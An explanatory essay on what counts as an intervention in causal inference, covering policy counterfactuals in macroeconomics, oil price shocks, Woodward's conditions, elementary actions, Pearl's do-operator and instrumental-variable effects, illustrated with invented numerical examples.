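In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) prove that in many standard models, economists can address Lucas's critique with much less than a full model of how people form their plans. The policy instrument is the variable that the policymaker controls, such as the central bank's interest rate. If people respond only to the instrument's current value and the values they expect later, two policies with the same expected path have the same effect, whether that path follows from a new rule or from announced exceptions to the old one.

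A two-year version of their example, with invented coefficients, shows how this works. Rising costs push up prices for two years, after which everything returns to normal. R₁ is the interest rate in the first year, and R₂ the rate that people expect in the second. All figures are percentage points above normal:

Inflation in year 1 = 15 − R₁ − 3R₂

Inflation in year 2 = 5 − R₂

If the second year's rate is a surprise, the actual rate replaces R₂ in the second equation. The central bank sets the interest rate at 1.5 times inflation under its old rule and at 4 times inflation under a stricter new rule.

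| Policy | Rate, year 1 | Inflation, year 1 | Rate, year 2 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| New rule, announced in advance | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Old rule, plus announced additions of 1.5 and 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| New rule, applied by surprise each year | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The announced rule and the announced additions have the same effect because people expect the same rates in both cases. An economist who has measured how people respond to such additions can therefore forecast the effect of the new rule without having seen it in use.

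An older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, imitates a new rule with a fresh surprise in each period, as in the last row. In the first year, people still expect the bank to follow the old rule in the second year and set a rate of 3.0 instead of 4.0. The bank then has to set a rate of 4.8 in the first year, twice as high as under the announced rule. Even then, inflation is twice as high as under that rule.

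This year's interest rate alone is not enough to forecast inflation. A rate of 2.4 in the first year leads to inflation of 0.6 if people expect a rate of 4.0 in the second year, and to inflation of 3.6 if they expect 3.0. The forecast no longer depends on how the policy is carried out once the researcher treats the whole expected path of interest rates as the variable, just as the spending formula depends on all future payments and not on what the government calls them.

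The result requires two main assumptions. The equations for the private economy must be linear, so that doubling a change in policy doubles its effect. They must also include only the path of the policy instrument, not the policy rule itself. McKay and Wolf show that many models in current use meet the second assumption, including some in which households differ greatly in wealth and some in which people are not fully rational.

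The second assumption fails when the policymaker and the public have different information. If the central bank raises its rate unexpectedly, people may infer that it has seen signs of a boom. How much they infer depends on the rule they think it follows, so the same path of interest rates can have different effects under different rules. In Lucas's account of the Phillips curve, for example, sellers use prices to guess what they cannot see, and they respond less to each price rise when policy makes inflation more erratic.

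Linearity is a poor assumption when a policy change moves the economy far from where it was. McKay and Wolf therefore recommend their method for comparing ways of responding to booms and recessions, but not for evaluating a change in the inflation target. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) adds that if people see a change as the start of a new regime rather than a variation within the old one, they may change how they make decisions, and estimates from past surprises will no longer apply.

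To imitate every possible path over 20 quarters, a researcher would also need estimates for 20 different kinds of surprise. McKay and Wolf had only two, one in which interest rates soon returned to normal and one in which they changed more gradually. They combined these to match several alternative rules as closely as possible after a fall in investment. The fit was good for most rules, including one that targets total spending in the economy, but poor for a rule that keeps the interest rate fixed.

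### Why the price of oil went up

Oil prices show that the cause of a change can matter even when no government chose the change. Kilian (2009), in *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike*, argues that whatever raises the oil price may also affect the economy in other ways. Economists had often asked how a price rise affects the economy if everything else stays the same, and he concludes that this question has no clear answer. Using monthly data from 1973 to 2007, Kilian separated three causes of oil price changes and estimated how the US economy responded to each.

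| Cause of the higher oil price | US economic output | US consumer prices |
|---|---|---|
| Producers supply less oil | Falls at once and stays clearly lower for two years | Little change |
| A global boom raises demand for all raw materials | Perhaps a small rise in the first year, then a clear fall by the third | Rise, most in the third year |
| Buyers fear future shortages | Falls gradually, most after three years | Lasting rise |

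In a global boom, foreign customers also buy more American goods. At first these extra sales offset the harm from expensive fuel, but they fade while the harm continues. Kilian uses this to explain why the sharp rise in oil prices after 2003 had not quickly led to a major recession.

The three causes also raised the oil price by different amounts, so some of the differences in the table could come from the size of the price rise. A loss of supply had only a small effect, which lasted about eight months, while fear of shortages raised the price immediately and by much more. Baumeister, Peersman and Van Robays (2009), in *The Economic Consequences of Oil Shocks*, controlled for this by scaling each cause to the same 10% rise in the long-run oil price. A global boom still raised output temporarily in all eight economies they studied, and a change in demand for oil alone still lowered it temporarily.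 A loss of supply permanently lowered output in countries that import energy, such as Japan, and permanently raised it in Canada and Norway, which export energy.

*Transmission channels, dynamic mediation, and higher-order impulse responses* (2025) estimates the effects of one of these causes in the United States. When news about supply raises the oil price by 10%, industrial production immediately falls by 0.21% and consumer prices rise by 0.14%. These estimates would be misleading if a global boom raised the oil price instead, because output may then rise at first. As with body weight, an estimate that ignores the cause of the change holds only for the mix of causes in the data.

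Economists still disagree about how common each cause is. Kilian attributes most large oil price rises to demand, while Caldara, Iacoviello and Cavallo (2016) find that global demand played a minor role. They also find that a fall in the oil price helps advanced economies whether it comes from supply or from demand specific to oil. This gives forecasters of output less reason to separate those two causes, but they still have reason to separate both from a global boom.

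In *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means*, an article on the 2026 war with Iran, Kilian, Plante and Richter explain that the prospect of losing oil supply can raise the oil price and reduce output, even if the loss never happens. Buyers who fear a shortage build up their stocks of oil, whereas buyers in an actual shortage use them up. The price may be the same in both cases, but if supply then returns to normal, buyers who stocked up have oil to spare, while those who drew down their stocks have to refill them.

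## Rabbits, vending machines and averages: when the available actions decide what causes what

A speed limit on the north road also changes traffic on the south road, because some drivers move there. Sibutramine changes weight but also raises blood pressure. We can tell that neither action changes one variable alone only because somebody found out what else it affects. For many actions nobody knows this yet, and philosophers and statisticians disagree about what would make an action an intervention on only one variable.

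### Woodward's conditions

The best-known answer comes from the philosopher James Woodward. In 2003 he set out three conditions for an ideal intervention on X, one that reveals the effect of X on an outcome Y. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, restates them:

- The action takes control of X, so that X no longer responds to its other causes.
- If the action affects Y, it does so only through X.
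- The action is statistically independent of anything that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.

In the job-training example, a lottery that decides who attends the course meets all three conditions. An advertisement is only a soft intervention, so it doesn't take control of enrolment. Compulsory sessions that clash with working hours lower earnings by a route other than the training. If an agency gives the places to people it considers motivated, its choice depends on motivation, which raises earnings anyway.

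An ideal intervention doesn't have to be something people can carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as a process from outside the system, with no essential link to human action. One of Woodward's examples is doubling the distance between the earth and the moon. We can't do this, but we can calculate from Newton's laws that the moon's tidal force would fall to an eighth of its current strength.

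The conditions are circular, because checking that an action affects Y only through X takes causal knowledge that the intervention was supposed to provide. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) illustrates the problem with a gift of stolen money. Suppose we want to know whether feeling wealthy makes a person happy, so we give them a large sum and tell them it is stolen. If they don't care where money comes from, we have changed only how wealthy they feel. Most people would care, so the gift would also affect their happiness directly. We can't tell whether the gift is a proper intervention until we know what makes this person happy.

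Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show how this circularity can protect a false model in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* They imagine a conversation about two quantities, A and B, that rise and fall together. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A varying around 0 as before. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia replies that he must have changed A as well, and asks him to try again. When he finds an action that sets B to 5 without affecting A, she takes this as proof that she was right.

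Someone who believed that B causes A could dismiss Omar's last test in the same way. From the example's figures, they would expect A to average 2.5 once B is 5. When A stayed at 0, they could insist that Omar had interfered with A.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this defence works for any model. If an action counts as do(B = 5) exactly when its results match the model's prediction, every model that fits the data from before the experiment will pass every experiment. A researcher can avoid this by limiting in advance what counts as an intervention, for example by deciding that each action changes only one variable directly. A result that no single change can explain would then refute the model.

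Strandin writes in *Higher seminar in the philosophy of science* that many critics consider the circularity fatal to Woodward's theory. Woodward has replied that he never meant to define causation in non-causal terms, and that the theory is useful for causal reasoning. This is a good reply for most experiments. To test whether a drug prevents heart attacks, researchers need to know that the coin flip assigning patients to the drug does not itself affect their hearts. They don't need to know beforehand whether the drug does, which is what the experiment tests.

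The reply is weaker when nobody understands the actions any better than the variables. Janzing and Garrido Mejia compare this situation to a sealed box with a row of dials and a row of knobs. We could open the box and trace the wires to find out whether a knob controls one dial directly, but tracing the wires between the dials would be no harder and would answer the original question. Some variables, such as gross national product, have no equivalent of wires to trace. It is hard to say which government policies would change gross national product directly and affect everything else only through it.

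### Causes relative to a decision

Heckerman and Shachter accept that a causal claim depends on the action, so they define one variable as causing another with respect to a particular decision. Suppose a doctor decides whether to recommend a drug. The recommendation can affect whether the patient recovers, but only if it affects whether the patient takes the drug. Taking the drug is then a cause of recovery with respect to the doctor's recommendation, and the recommendation is a direct intervention on taking the drug.

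Other decisions that lead the patient to take the drug may also affect recovery in other ways. The doctor could pay the patient to take it. A small payment would probably affect recovery only through the drug, but the patient might spend a large one on better health care. The doctor could also give the drug secretly. If the drug works chemically and has no placebo effect, this too is a direct intervention on taking the drug. If it works only as a placebo, a patient who takes it unknowingly loses the benefit, so the secrecy affects recovery by a separate route. Whether giving the drug secretly is a direct intervention therefore depends on how the drug works.

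The decision can also determine whether there is any effect at all. Heckerman and Shachter ask whether a person's sex affects their risk of breast cancer. Two ways to change a person's sex would be to alter the chromosomes at conception or to operate at birth. Somebody could reasonably believe that the first would change the risk and the second would not. For this person, sex causes breast cancer with respect to the first decision but not the second.

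This makes causal claims more precise, but whoever makes them still needs causal knowledge. The doctor has to judge whether recovery could differ between two choices even if the patient takes the drug in both. Heckerman and Shachter assume that people can easily answer such questions and report that decision makers are comfortable doing so, but a doctor can be comfortable with an answer and still be wrong about a placebo effect.

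### What can make an intervention ambiguous

Dong proposes that an intervention on X is well defined for a particular study if the effect of X on Y would be definite under ideal interventions, and if researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they actually have. The table lists three ways an intervention can be ambiguous.

| Source of the ambiguity | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
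| The effect of X differs between its parts or between settings | Total cholesterol | Measure the parts separately, or compare similar settings |
| People disagree about what X is | Race | Clarify the concept, or choose another variable |
| The action has side effects | Exercise as a way to lose weight | Estimate the side effect and subtract it |

The effect of biodiversity on stability, for example, differs between settings. Two habitats can be equally diverse but differ in how their species interact, so one may be more stable than the other. Dong thinks biodiversity can still count as a cause of stability if researchers compare habitats where species interact in similar ways.

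When people imagine changing someone's race, they may not even be imagining the same change. Some would change the person's genes, others would also change their upbringing, and others would say that race depends on ancestry, so the person's ancestors would have to be different too. These changes could have quite different effects on the person's wages, for instance. Dong recommends avoiding race as a causal variable unless researchers first say what they mean by it.

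Side effects are often easier to handle. In the small model of body weight, for example, subtracting the direct benefit of exercise from its total effect leaves the effect of losing weight. Dong therefore argues, as Pearl does, that the effect of obesity is not undefined just because diet and exercise give different results.

The effect could still be undefined if different kinds of fat affect health differently, as the liposuction study suggests. Subtraction can't solve that problem, but measuring each kind of fat separately might.

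Dong calls the proposal a sketch and doubts that anyone will find a rigorous definition. The proposal does help researchers decide what to do when two studies disagree, but it still refers to ideal interventions, so the circularity in Woodward's conditions remains.

### Starting from the actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, the journal version of their 2022 paper, try to escape the circle by reversing the order of the definitions. They don't use a causal graph to decide which actions are interventions. They start with a list of elementary actions, simple things that somebody outside the system can do to it, and derive the graph from the list. X causes Y, relative to the list, if it contains only two kinds of action:

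- actions that change X and keep the relation of Y to X
- actions that keep X and change the relation of Y to X.

One of their examples is a child who puts a ball on a sloping track, with a sensor that measures its speed at the bottom. An older child may start the ball higher up, but a ball released from any given position still reaches the same speed. Moving the sensor changes the measured speed for each position, but not where the child puts the ball. Together, these facts imply that the starting position causes the measured speed.

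Speed would cause position only if some simple action changed the speeds without changing how likely a ball measured at a given speed was to have started from each point on the track. To do this, somebody would have to move the sensor and change the child's behaviour in a carefully matched way.

**The rabbit hutch.** Ten rabbits live in a hutch. The total they eat in a day always equals the number of rabbits times the average each one eats, so this equation cannot show whether the total causes the average or the reverse. Suppose each rabbit wants 100 g of food a day, or 120 g after an appetiser. The owner provides 2,000 g when food is plentiful and 600 g when it is short. The table uses these invented figures to show what happens after each action.

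| Action | Plentiful: total | Plentiful: per rabbit | Short: total | Short: per rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 g | 100 g | 600 g | 60 g |
| Add two rabbits | 1,200 g | 100 g | 600 g | 50 g |
| Provide 120 g more food | 1,000 g | 100 g | 720 g | 72 g |
| Give an appetiser | 1,200 g | 120 g | 600 g | 60 g |

When food is plentiful, appetite limits how much the rabbits eat. The appetiser raises both the amount per rabbit and the total, and the total is still ten times the amount per rabbit. Adding rabbits changes this relation but not the amount per rabbit, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, supply limits how much the rabbits eat. Extra food raises both amounts without changing the relation between them, while adding rabbits changes only the amount per rabbit, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

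When food is plentiful, the owner can raise the total to 1,200 g either by adding rabbits, in which case each rabbit eats 100 g, or by giving an appetiser, in which case each eats 120 g. According to the definition, only adding rabbits is an intervention on the total. The appetiser is an intervention on the amount per rabbit, and the total rises as a result.

When the food supply is between plenty and shortage, there may be no answer to which amount causes the other. If the owner provided 1,100 g, adding two rabbits would raise the total eaten to 1,100 g and lower the amount per rabbit to about 92 g. This action changes both amounts and the relation between them, so neither counts as the cause of the other.

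**The vending machine.** When a customer buys cigarettes from a machine, the money causes the packet to come out. Suppose that in one day the machine sells 50 packets at 8 euros each and takes 400 euros. If somebody persuades ten smokers not to buy, it sells 40 packets and takes 320 euros, still 8 euros a packet. If the owner instead raises the price by 10 cents and no customer is put off, it still sells 50 packets but takes 405 euros. The first action changes both totals and keeps the relation between them, while the second changes only the money. So in the daily totals, the number of packets causes the amount of money, which is the reverse of the order in each sale.

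This arrow is useful for connecting the machine to other variables. Suppose that rain keeps some smokers at home, and that a small tax, unrelated to the weather, sometimes raises the price. The graph then has arrows from rain to packets, from packets to money and from tax to money. It correctly implies that once we know how many packets the machine sold, knowing the weather doesn't help us predict how much money it took. Janzing and Garrido Mejia show that graphs derived from elementary actions fit into larger graphs in this way, and regard this as the main justification for their definition.

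The causal direction is less clear if a change in price also affects how much people buy. Janzing and Garrido Mejia imagine two farmers who trade potatoes for eggs. One sees the potatoes as goods sold and the eggs as revenue, and the other sees them the other way around. Janzing and Garrido Mejia suggest treating the potatoes as the cause if a new exchange rate mostly changes the number of eggs traded. If both quantities change a good deal, neither is clearly the cause.

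**The hours of a day.** A person divides each day between work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These must add up to 24 hours, so nobody can work an extra hour without giving up an hour of something else. If somebody exercises an hour more and works an hour less, it is unclear whether they have intervened on exercise or on work. We might go by what they intended, though people don't always know their own motives.

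It is impossible to isolate the effect of work on health, because an extra hour of work must replace an hour of something else. Suppose that each hour of exercise adds 3 points to a health score, each hour of sleep adds 2, each hour of work subtracts 1, and other time has no effect. An extra hour of work then lowers the score by 4 points if it replaces exercise, 3 if it replaces sleep and 1 if it replaces other time.

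Only the differences between activities' hourly effects are meaningful, such as the 4 points between exercise and work. Even the figure of −1 for work is arbitrary, because we could add 1 to the hourly effect of every activity, which would raise each day's score by 24, and then subtract 24 from the score. The new model would make the same prediction for every possible day, but in it an hour of work would have no effect on health.

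A list of elementary actions doesn't fully solve this problem. We could decide that any extra work, exercise or sleep always comes out of other time, which would make other time the effect of the other three. But the definition would also require an action that changes other time without changing the other three, which is impossible because the length of the day is fixed.

### Two averages with no fixed direction

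In the cholesterol example, the size of an aggregate's effect depended on which parts an action changed. Janzing and Garrido Mejia show that the direction of causation between two aggregates can depend on this too. In their example, X₁ causes Y₁, with Y₁ = X₁, and Y₂ causes X₂, with X₂ = Y₂. The two aggregates are the average of the Xs and the average of the Ys.

To make this concrete, let X be a firm's spending on advertising and Y its sales, in suitable units. At the first firm, advertising brings in customers. At the second, advertising has no effect, but the managers set the budget according to sales. To raise an average of two numbers by 1, the numbers must rise by 2 in total. (Janzing and Garrido Mejia's formula makes them rise by only 1 in total, which raises the average by half as much as they intend, but this slip doesn't affect the argument.)

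| Action | Average advertising | Average sales |
|---|---|---|
| Raise advertising at the first firm by 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise sales at the first firm by 2 by other means | 0 | +1 |
| Raise advertising at the second firm by 2 | +1 | 0 |
| Raise sales at the second firm by 2 | +1 | +1 |

A consultant who works only with the first firm can raise both averages by advertising more, or raise average sales alone. For this consultant, average advertising causes average sales. A consultant who works only with the second firm can raise both averages by increasing sales, or raise average advertising alone. This consultant will conclude that average sales cause average advertising. Both are right about the actions available to them. For someone who can act on both firms, neither average causes the other.

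Studying the two firms separately would be simpler, but economists often have only totals and averages. If average advertising and average sales rise together, the question of which causes the other may have no answer until someone specifies which firms will act.

### Who decides which actions are elementary?

The definition prevents Sofia's kind of defence if researchers fix the list of actions before they see the results. If a 10-cent price rise then reduced the number of packets sold, they would have to give up the arrow from packets to money.

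This approach still requires causal knowledge, since the claim that an appetiser makes rabbits eat more is itself causal. Janzing and Garrido Mejia also assume that the state of the system doesn't influence the actions, and that X and Y have no hidden common cause. But they offer a way to derive causal relations between variables from the effects of actions. This is progress, because anyone can give rabbits an appetiser and observe how much they eat.

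A more serious objection is that adding one action to the list can remove an arrow. Janzing and Garrido Mejia discuss a shop that sells laptops and laptop rucksacks. A laptop campaign sells more laptops but doesn't change the share of laptop buyers who also buy a rucksack. A rucksack campaign raises this share without selling more laptops. The decision to buy a laptop therefore causes the decision to buy a rucksack. But adding a campaign that discounts both products would remove this arrow, because it would change both laptop sales and the share of laptop buyers who take a rucksack.

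They could reply that the joint offer is not elementary, because it combines two simpler campaigns. But they admit that calling the other campaigns elementary is debatable, and they leave open where the distinction comes from. They point to quantum computing, where physicists treat an operation as elementary if a known physical interaction can carry it out. Marketing and economic policy have no comparable standard.

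Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which this choice decides whether a model is correct. A person can walk to one of six places, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, two places have a reward and one has a penalty. A model that records only the side predicts a two-in-three chance of a reward for going left. Suppose only the simplest way of going left counts as an intervention. If the simplest way is to pick one of the three places at random, the model is correct. If it is to take the fewest steps, the person always goes to the nearest place, which has the penalty, and the model is wrong.

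Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out a strange consequence of their definition. Suppose someone can move money between a current account and a savings account, but their salary and bills go through the current account. A transfer changes both balances but not their sum, while a bill changes only the current balance, so by their definition the savings balance causes the current balance.

The example can be extended to three accounts, A, B and C, with transfers possible between A and B and between B and C. If salary and bills go through A, the arrows run from C to B, from C to A and from B to A. If they go through C instead, all three arrows reverse, although the transfers between the accounts work as before. Janzing and Garrido Mejia, whose own version uses coloured balls in an urn, concede that such a reversal contradicts the spirit of modularity, the idea that each equation is a separate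 mechanism. They say readers may see it as a reason not to interpret the equations causally at all, but they think the direction of abstract causal relations may well depend on such context.

The reversal changes what an intervention on B means, but not the forecast for any particular transfer. Moving 100 euros from A to B raises B by 100 and lowers A by 100, whichever way the arrows run. But raising B by 100 means taking the money from A if salary and bills go through A, and from C if they go through C. The notation do(B = b) is the same in both cases, so you need the list of actions to tell which account the money came from.

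## How to put the means into a causal model and test whether it matters

In the example with three bank accounts, the instruction do(B = b) did not specify which account the money came from. A researcher can remove this kind of ambiguity by adding the means to the causal graph as a variable, with an arrow to everything it directly affects. The graph then shows which effects of the means do not pass through X, and the researcher can sometimes tell from data whether an arrow is missing.

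### The means as a node

Pearl's 1994 paper *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* starts from the difference between reading a barometer and tampering with it. A low reading is a sign of a storm, but not if somebody has forced the needle down. One way to model the tampering is to add variables such as "squeezing the barometer" and "heating the barometer". Pearl preferred not to add them, partly because somebody would have to list every relevant action in advance. A model of an electrical circuit, for example, would need a variable for every component an engineer might replace.

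Pearl gave X an extra cause, F. When F is "idle", X responds to its usual causes, and when F is do(x), X equals x whatever those causes are. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) notes that this gives the same predictions as deleting the equation for X.

The statistician Philip Dawid bases his approach on such variables. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), he credits Pearl with pioneering them and is puzzled that Pearl soon stopped using them. In *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024), Dawid explains that X describes which value a variable took, while F describes how it came to take that value. But his F, like Pearl's, distinguishes only intervention from no intervention.

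We can represent the means by a variable I that takes a different value for each method. In the job-training example, Z is motivation, X is enrolment and Y is earnings, with Y = 2X + 3Z. If nobody enrols, average earnings are 1.5. The table shows three ways of enrolling everyone.

| Means | Arrows from I | Gain through X | Gain by other routes | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone a place | To X | 2 | 0 | 2 |
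| Order everyone to attend during working hours | To X and Y | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Give everyone a place and motivate them | To X and Z | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

An arrow from I to Y can also represent a means that changes the equation for Y, such as an order that makes people concentrate less or the announced tax rebates that changed how much households spent. In the textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions* (2016), Pearl, Glymour and Jewell say that researchers must add any side effects to the model. They point out that a drug may work differently for people forced to take it against their religious beliefs.

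The same graph can also represent soft interventions. According to *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019), a hard intervention makes the new node the only cause of X, while a soft one adds the node to the existing causes. An advertisement for the course is soft, so it leaves the arrow from motivation to enrolment in place. The definition in *Causal inference amid missingness-specific independencies and mechanism shifts* (2025) also allows a soft intervention to replace the causes of X with different ones. For example, an agency that gave out places by exam marks would remove the arrow from motivation and add one from marks.

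### When a missing arrow shows up in the data

If no arrow runs from I to Y, we might expect the means not to matter once we know X. Dawid writes this condition as "Y is independent of F, given X" and warns that it rarely holds.

The training example shows why. Without an intervention, people who enrol earn 4.7 on average. Suppose an advertisement with no side effects raises enrolment among unmotivated people from 10% to 20%. Out of every 100 people, 45 motivated people earning 5 and 10 unmotivated people earning 2 now enrol. The average among those who enrol falls to about 4.45 because the advertisement has changed who enrols.

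Pearl's weaker condition compares people who have the same value of X and the same causes of X. Motivated people who enrol earn 5 with or without the advertisement, and unmotivated people who enrol earn 2. A researcher who has not recorded motivation could easily mistake the fall from 4.7 to 4.45 for a harmful side effect.

Sometimes nobody knows which arrows to draw from the means. In *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016) propose learning them from data. The researcher pools data from different settings, adds variables that describe how the settings differ, and runs an algorithm that searches for a causal graph.

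Their example is whether violent computer games make pupils aggressive. Some countries may have banned the most violent games, and some schools may have programmes to reduce aggression. If pupils in countries with a ban play less and are less aggressive, but the ban does not help predict aggression among pupils who play equally often, this suggests that playing causes aggression, that the ban works only through playing, and that playing and aggression have no hidden common cause. The reasoning assumes that pupils' behaviour did not lead to the ban. This assumption would be wrong if a government banned the games because of violence in schools.

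### The part that passes through X

Suppose a campaign changed people's motivation but left them free to decide whether to enrol. Moving Z from 0 to 1 for everyone would raise enrolment from 10% to 90%, and average earnings from 0.2 to 4.8. Enrolment accounts for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 of this 4.6 rise, and the other 3 comes directly from motivation.

Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, prove a general version of this result. They ask how obesity at age 20 affects the risk of cancer by age 50. They distinguish causes of obesity that affect cancer only through obesity, perhaps including certain genes, from causes that may also affect cancer directly, such as diet and exercise.

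If an action changes only causes that work through obesity, its effect equals that of do(X = x), and the choice of action makes no difference. The action may still have to vary from person to person, because some people stay lean easily and others do not. If an action changes diet or exercise, do(X = x) includes only the part of its effect that works through obesity, so two diets that produce the same weight can have different effects on cancer.

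A randomised trial of a diet does not remove this problem, because it would measure the effect of the diet and not of obesity, like the trials in Hernán and Taubman's thought experiment. This is true even if do(obesity) is meaningful, as Pearl believes.

The division into two parts is also less clear when the causes reinforce each other. Suppose the course is worth 4 units to motivated people and 2 to the rest, so that Y = 2X + 3Z + 2XZ. Moving Z from 0 to 1 now raises average earnings from 0.2 to 6.6, a gain of 6.4. Enrolment still rises by 80 percentage points, but there are at least three ways to calculate its contribution:

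- **The value of the course to motivated people:** 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.
- **Its value to unmotivated people:** 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.
- **Its average value under do(X):** 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

Part of the gain requires both enrolment and motivation, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them. Etievant and Viallon show that in such models the part of an action's effect that passes through X generally differs from the effect of do(X = x) and can depend on how the action changes the other causes.

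### Forecasting from an effect nobody can produce directly

Pearl's 2019 formula predicts the result of an action by averaging the effects of setting X to each of its values, weighted by how often the action produces that value. In the original training example, average earnings are 3.5 if everyone enrols and 1.5 if nobody does. For the motivation campaign, the formula predicts average earnings of 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 3.3 when everyone is motivated and 1.7 when nobody is. The difference of 1.6 is correct for the part of the campaign's effect that passes through enrolment, but it leaves out the other 3.

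This is why the formula applies only to actions that work entirely through X. Pearl notes that its other condition, that X and Y have no hidden common cause, is unnecessary in linear models. The two advertisements from the start raise enrolment equally but among different people. If the course is worth 2 to everyone, the formula correctly predicts equal gains from both, even if nobody has measured motivation. If the course is worth 4 to motivated people, the formula predicts a gain of 0.15 from both, which is too low for the advertisement that reaches motivated people and too high for the other.

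Pearl describes three uses for do(x) when nobody can set X directly. The first is to decide whether it is worth looking for better ways to change X, as with obesity.

The second is to apply results from one means to another. If a trial of an old drug has shown how much each unit of X affects the outcome, researchers can forecast a new drug's benefit by measuring only how much it changes X. The forecast for obicetrapib uses this reasoning, with LDL as X and statins as the old drug.

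Third, the means can serve as a step in a calculation. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and a hidden gene affects both smoking and cancer but not tar. Half the population smokes. Tar is present in 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. The table shows invented cancer risks.

| | No tar | Tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 2% | 6% |
| Smokers | 4% | 8% |

Smokers have an average risk of 7.2% and non-smokers 2.8%, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. Part of this difference comes from the gene, which the researcher cannot measure. But tar adds 4 points to the risk in both groups, so the effect of do(tar) is 4 points. Smoking makes tar 60 percentage points more common, so it raises the risk by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points.

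This method is called the front-door formula. It uses do(tar) to calculate the effect of smoking, although nobody has to set the amount of tar. Pearl compares this to using complex numbers to prove results about real numbers.

The result also gives Pearl an indirect test of do(tar). In principle, researchers could randomly assign people to smoke and measure whether their risk rises by 2.4 points. If it rose by 3.4, something in the graph would be wrong. Smoking might cause cancer by another route, or the gene might affect tar. A rise of 2.4 would support the graph but not prove it, because two errors could cancel out.

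Other tests need no experiment. Suppose motivation affects enrolment only by leading people to attend an information evening, and the evening affects earnings only through enrolment. Adjusting for motivation should then give the same estimate of the course's effect as adjusting for attendance. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the graph is wrong. Such tests require a graph that gives more than one way to calculate the same effect, and many graphs do not.

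Pearl compares the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error but needs a causal model to predict the effects of actions it has never tried.

### The same rise in X, but for different people

As the two advertisements showed, means without side effects can still have different effects, and the difference can be larger than in that example. Suppose X is weekly hours of tutoring at a school and Y is a test score. Each hour raises scores by 4 points for the half of the pupils who have fallen behind and does nothing for the other half. The school could have teachers choose who gets tutoring, which would reach only pupils who have fallen behind, or it could put up a sign-up sheet, which only the other pupils would use.

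| Means | Extra hours, pupils behind | Extra hours, other pupils | Average rise in hours | Average rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers choose | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Sign-up sheet | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half an hour for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three means work only through tutoring, so the graph needs no arrow from the means to the score. It must also include a variable for whether a pupil has fallen behind, because falling behind affects both how the pupil responds to the means and how much tutoring helps.

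In 1994, the economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist worked out what this implies for experiments in which people can ignore their assignment. Suppose a lottery offers free places on the training course. Some people would enrol without the offer, and others would not enrol even with it. The offer can change earnings only for people who enrol because of it. Dividing the rise in average earnings by the rise in enrolment therefore gives the average effect for that group, which Imbens and Angrist called the local average treatment effect.

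The two advertisements give different local effects if the course raises earnings by 4 for motivated people and by 2 for the rest. The one that attracts unmotivated people raises enrolment by 0.05 and average earnings by 0.1, so the estimate is 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. The other raises enrolment by the same amount and average earnings by 0.2, so the estimate is 4. Both estimates are correct for the people each advertisement attracts, but the average effect across the population is 3.

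The method also assumes that the offer doesn't discourage anyone from enrolling. Suppose an advertisement attracts 20% of the unmotivated people but puts off 10% of the motivated ones. Enrolment still rises by 5 percentage points, but the gains and losses in earnings cancel out, so the estimate is zero even though the course helps everyone who takes it.

Whether a local effect is useful depends on the decision. Angrist used the US draft lottery during the Vietnam War to estimate how military service affected later earnings. His estimate applies to men who served because of the lottery, so it could help decide how much to compensate them. It is less reliable for predicting the effect on volunteers, or on everyone if service became compulsory.

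The economists James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil proposed starting from the policy instead. Their policy-relevant treatment effect is the change in the average outcome for each additional person the policy brings into treatment. Zhou and Opacic (2022), in *Marginal Interventional Effects*, define a version for the whole population:

Effect per additional participant = (change in average outcome) / (change in share treated)

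They give the example of two ways to increase college attendance, a tuition subsidy for everyone and financial aid for poorer students. Suppose, with invented figures, that college raises yearly earnings by $10,000 for students from poor families and by $6,000 for others. If half the students attracted by the subsidy are poor, the average gain per additional student is $8,000. If nine in ten of those attracted by the aid are poor, it is $9,600.

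The size of a policy can matter too, because a small subsidy may attract different students from a large one. Zhou and Opacic therefore define the effect per person of a very small change in the policy. Their method assumes that the policy does not change what anyone would earn with or without college. This assumption could fail in a large expansion if a sudden increase in graduates lowered their wages.

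### Randomising the means

The most direct way to test whether the means matters is to randomly assign people to one of two means, or to neither, and adjust the strength of each means so that both raise X by the same amount. If the outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the means matters. The Kyoto trial could not show this because prices cut electricity use much more than appeals did. The Kenyan trial came closer, since both organisations gave schools an extra teacher for roughly the same time.

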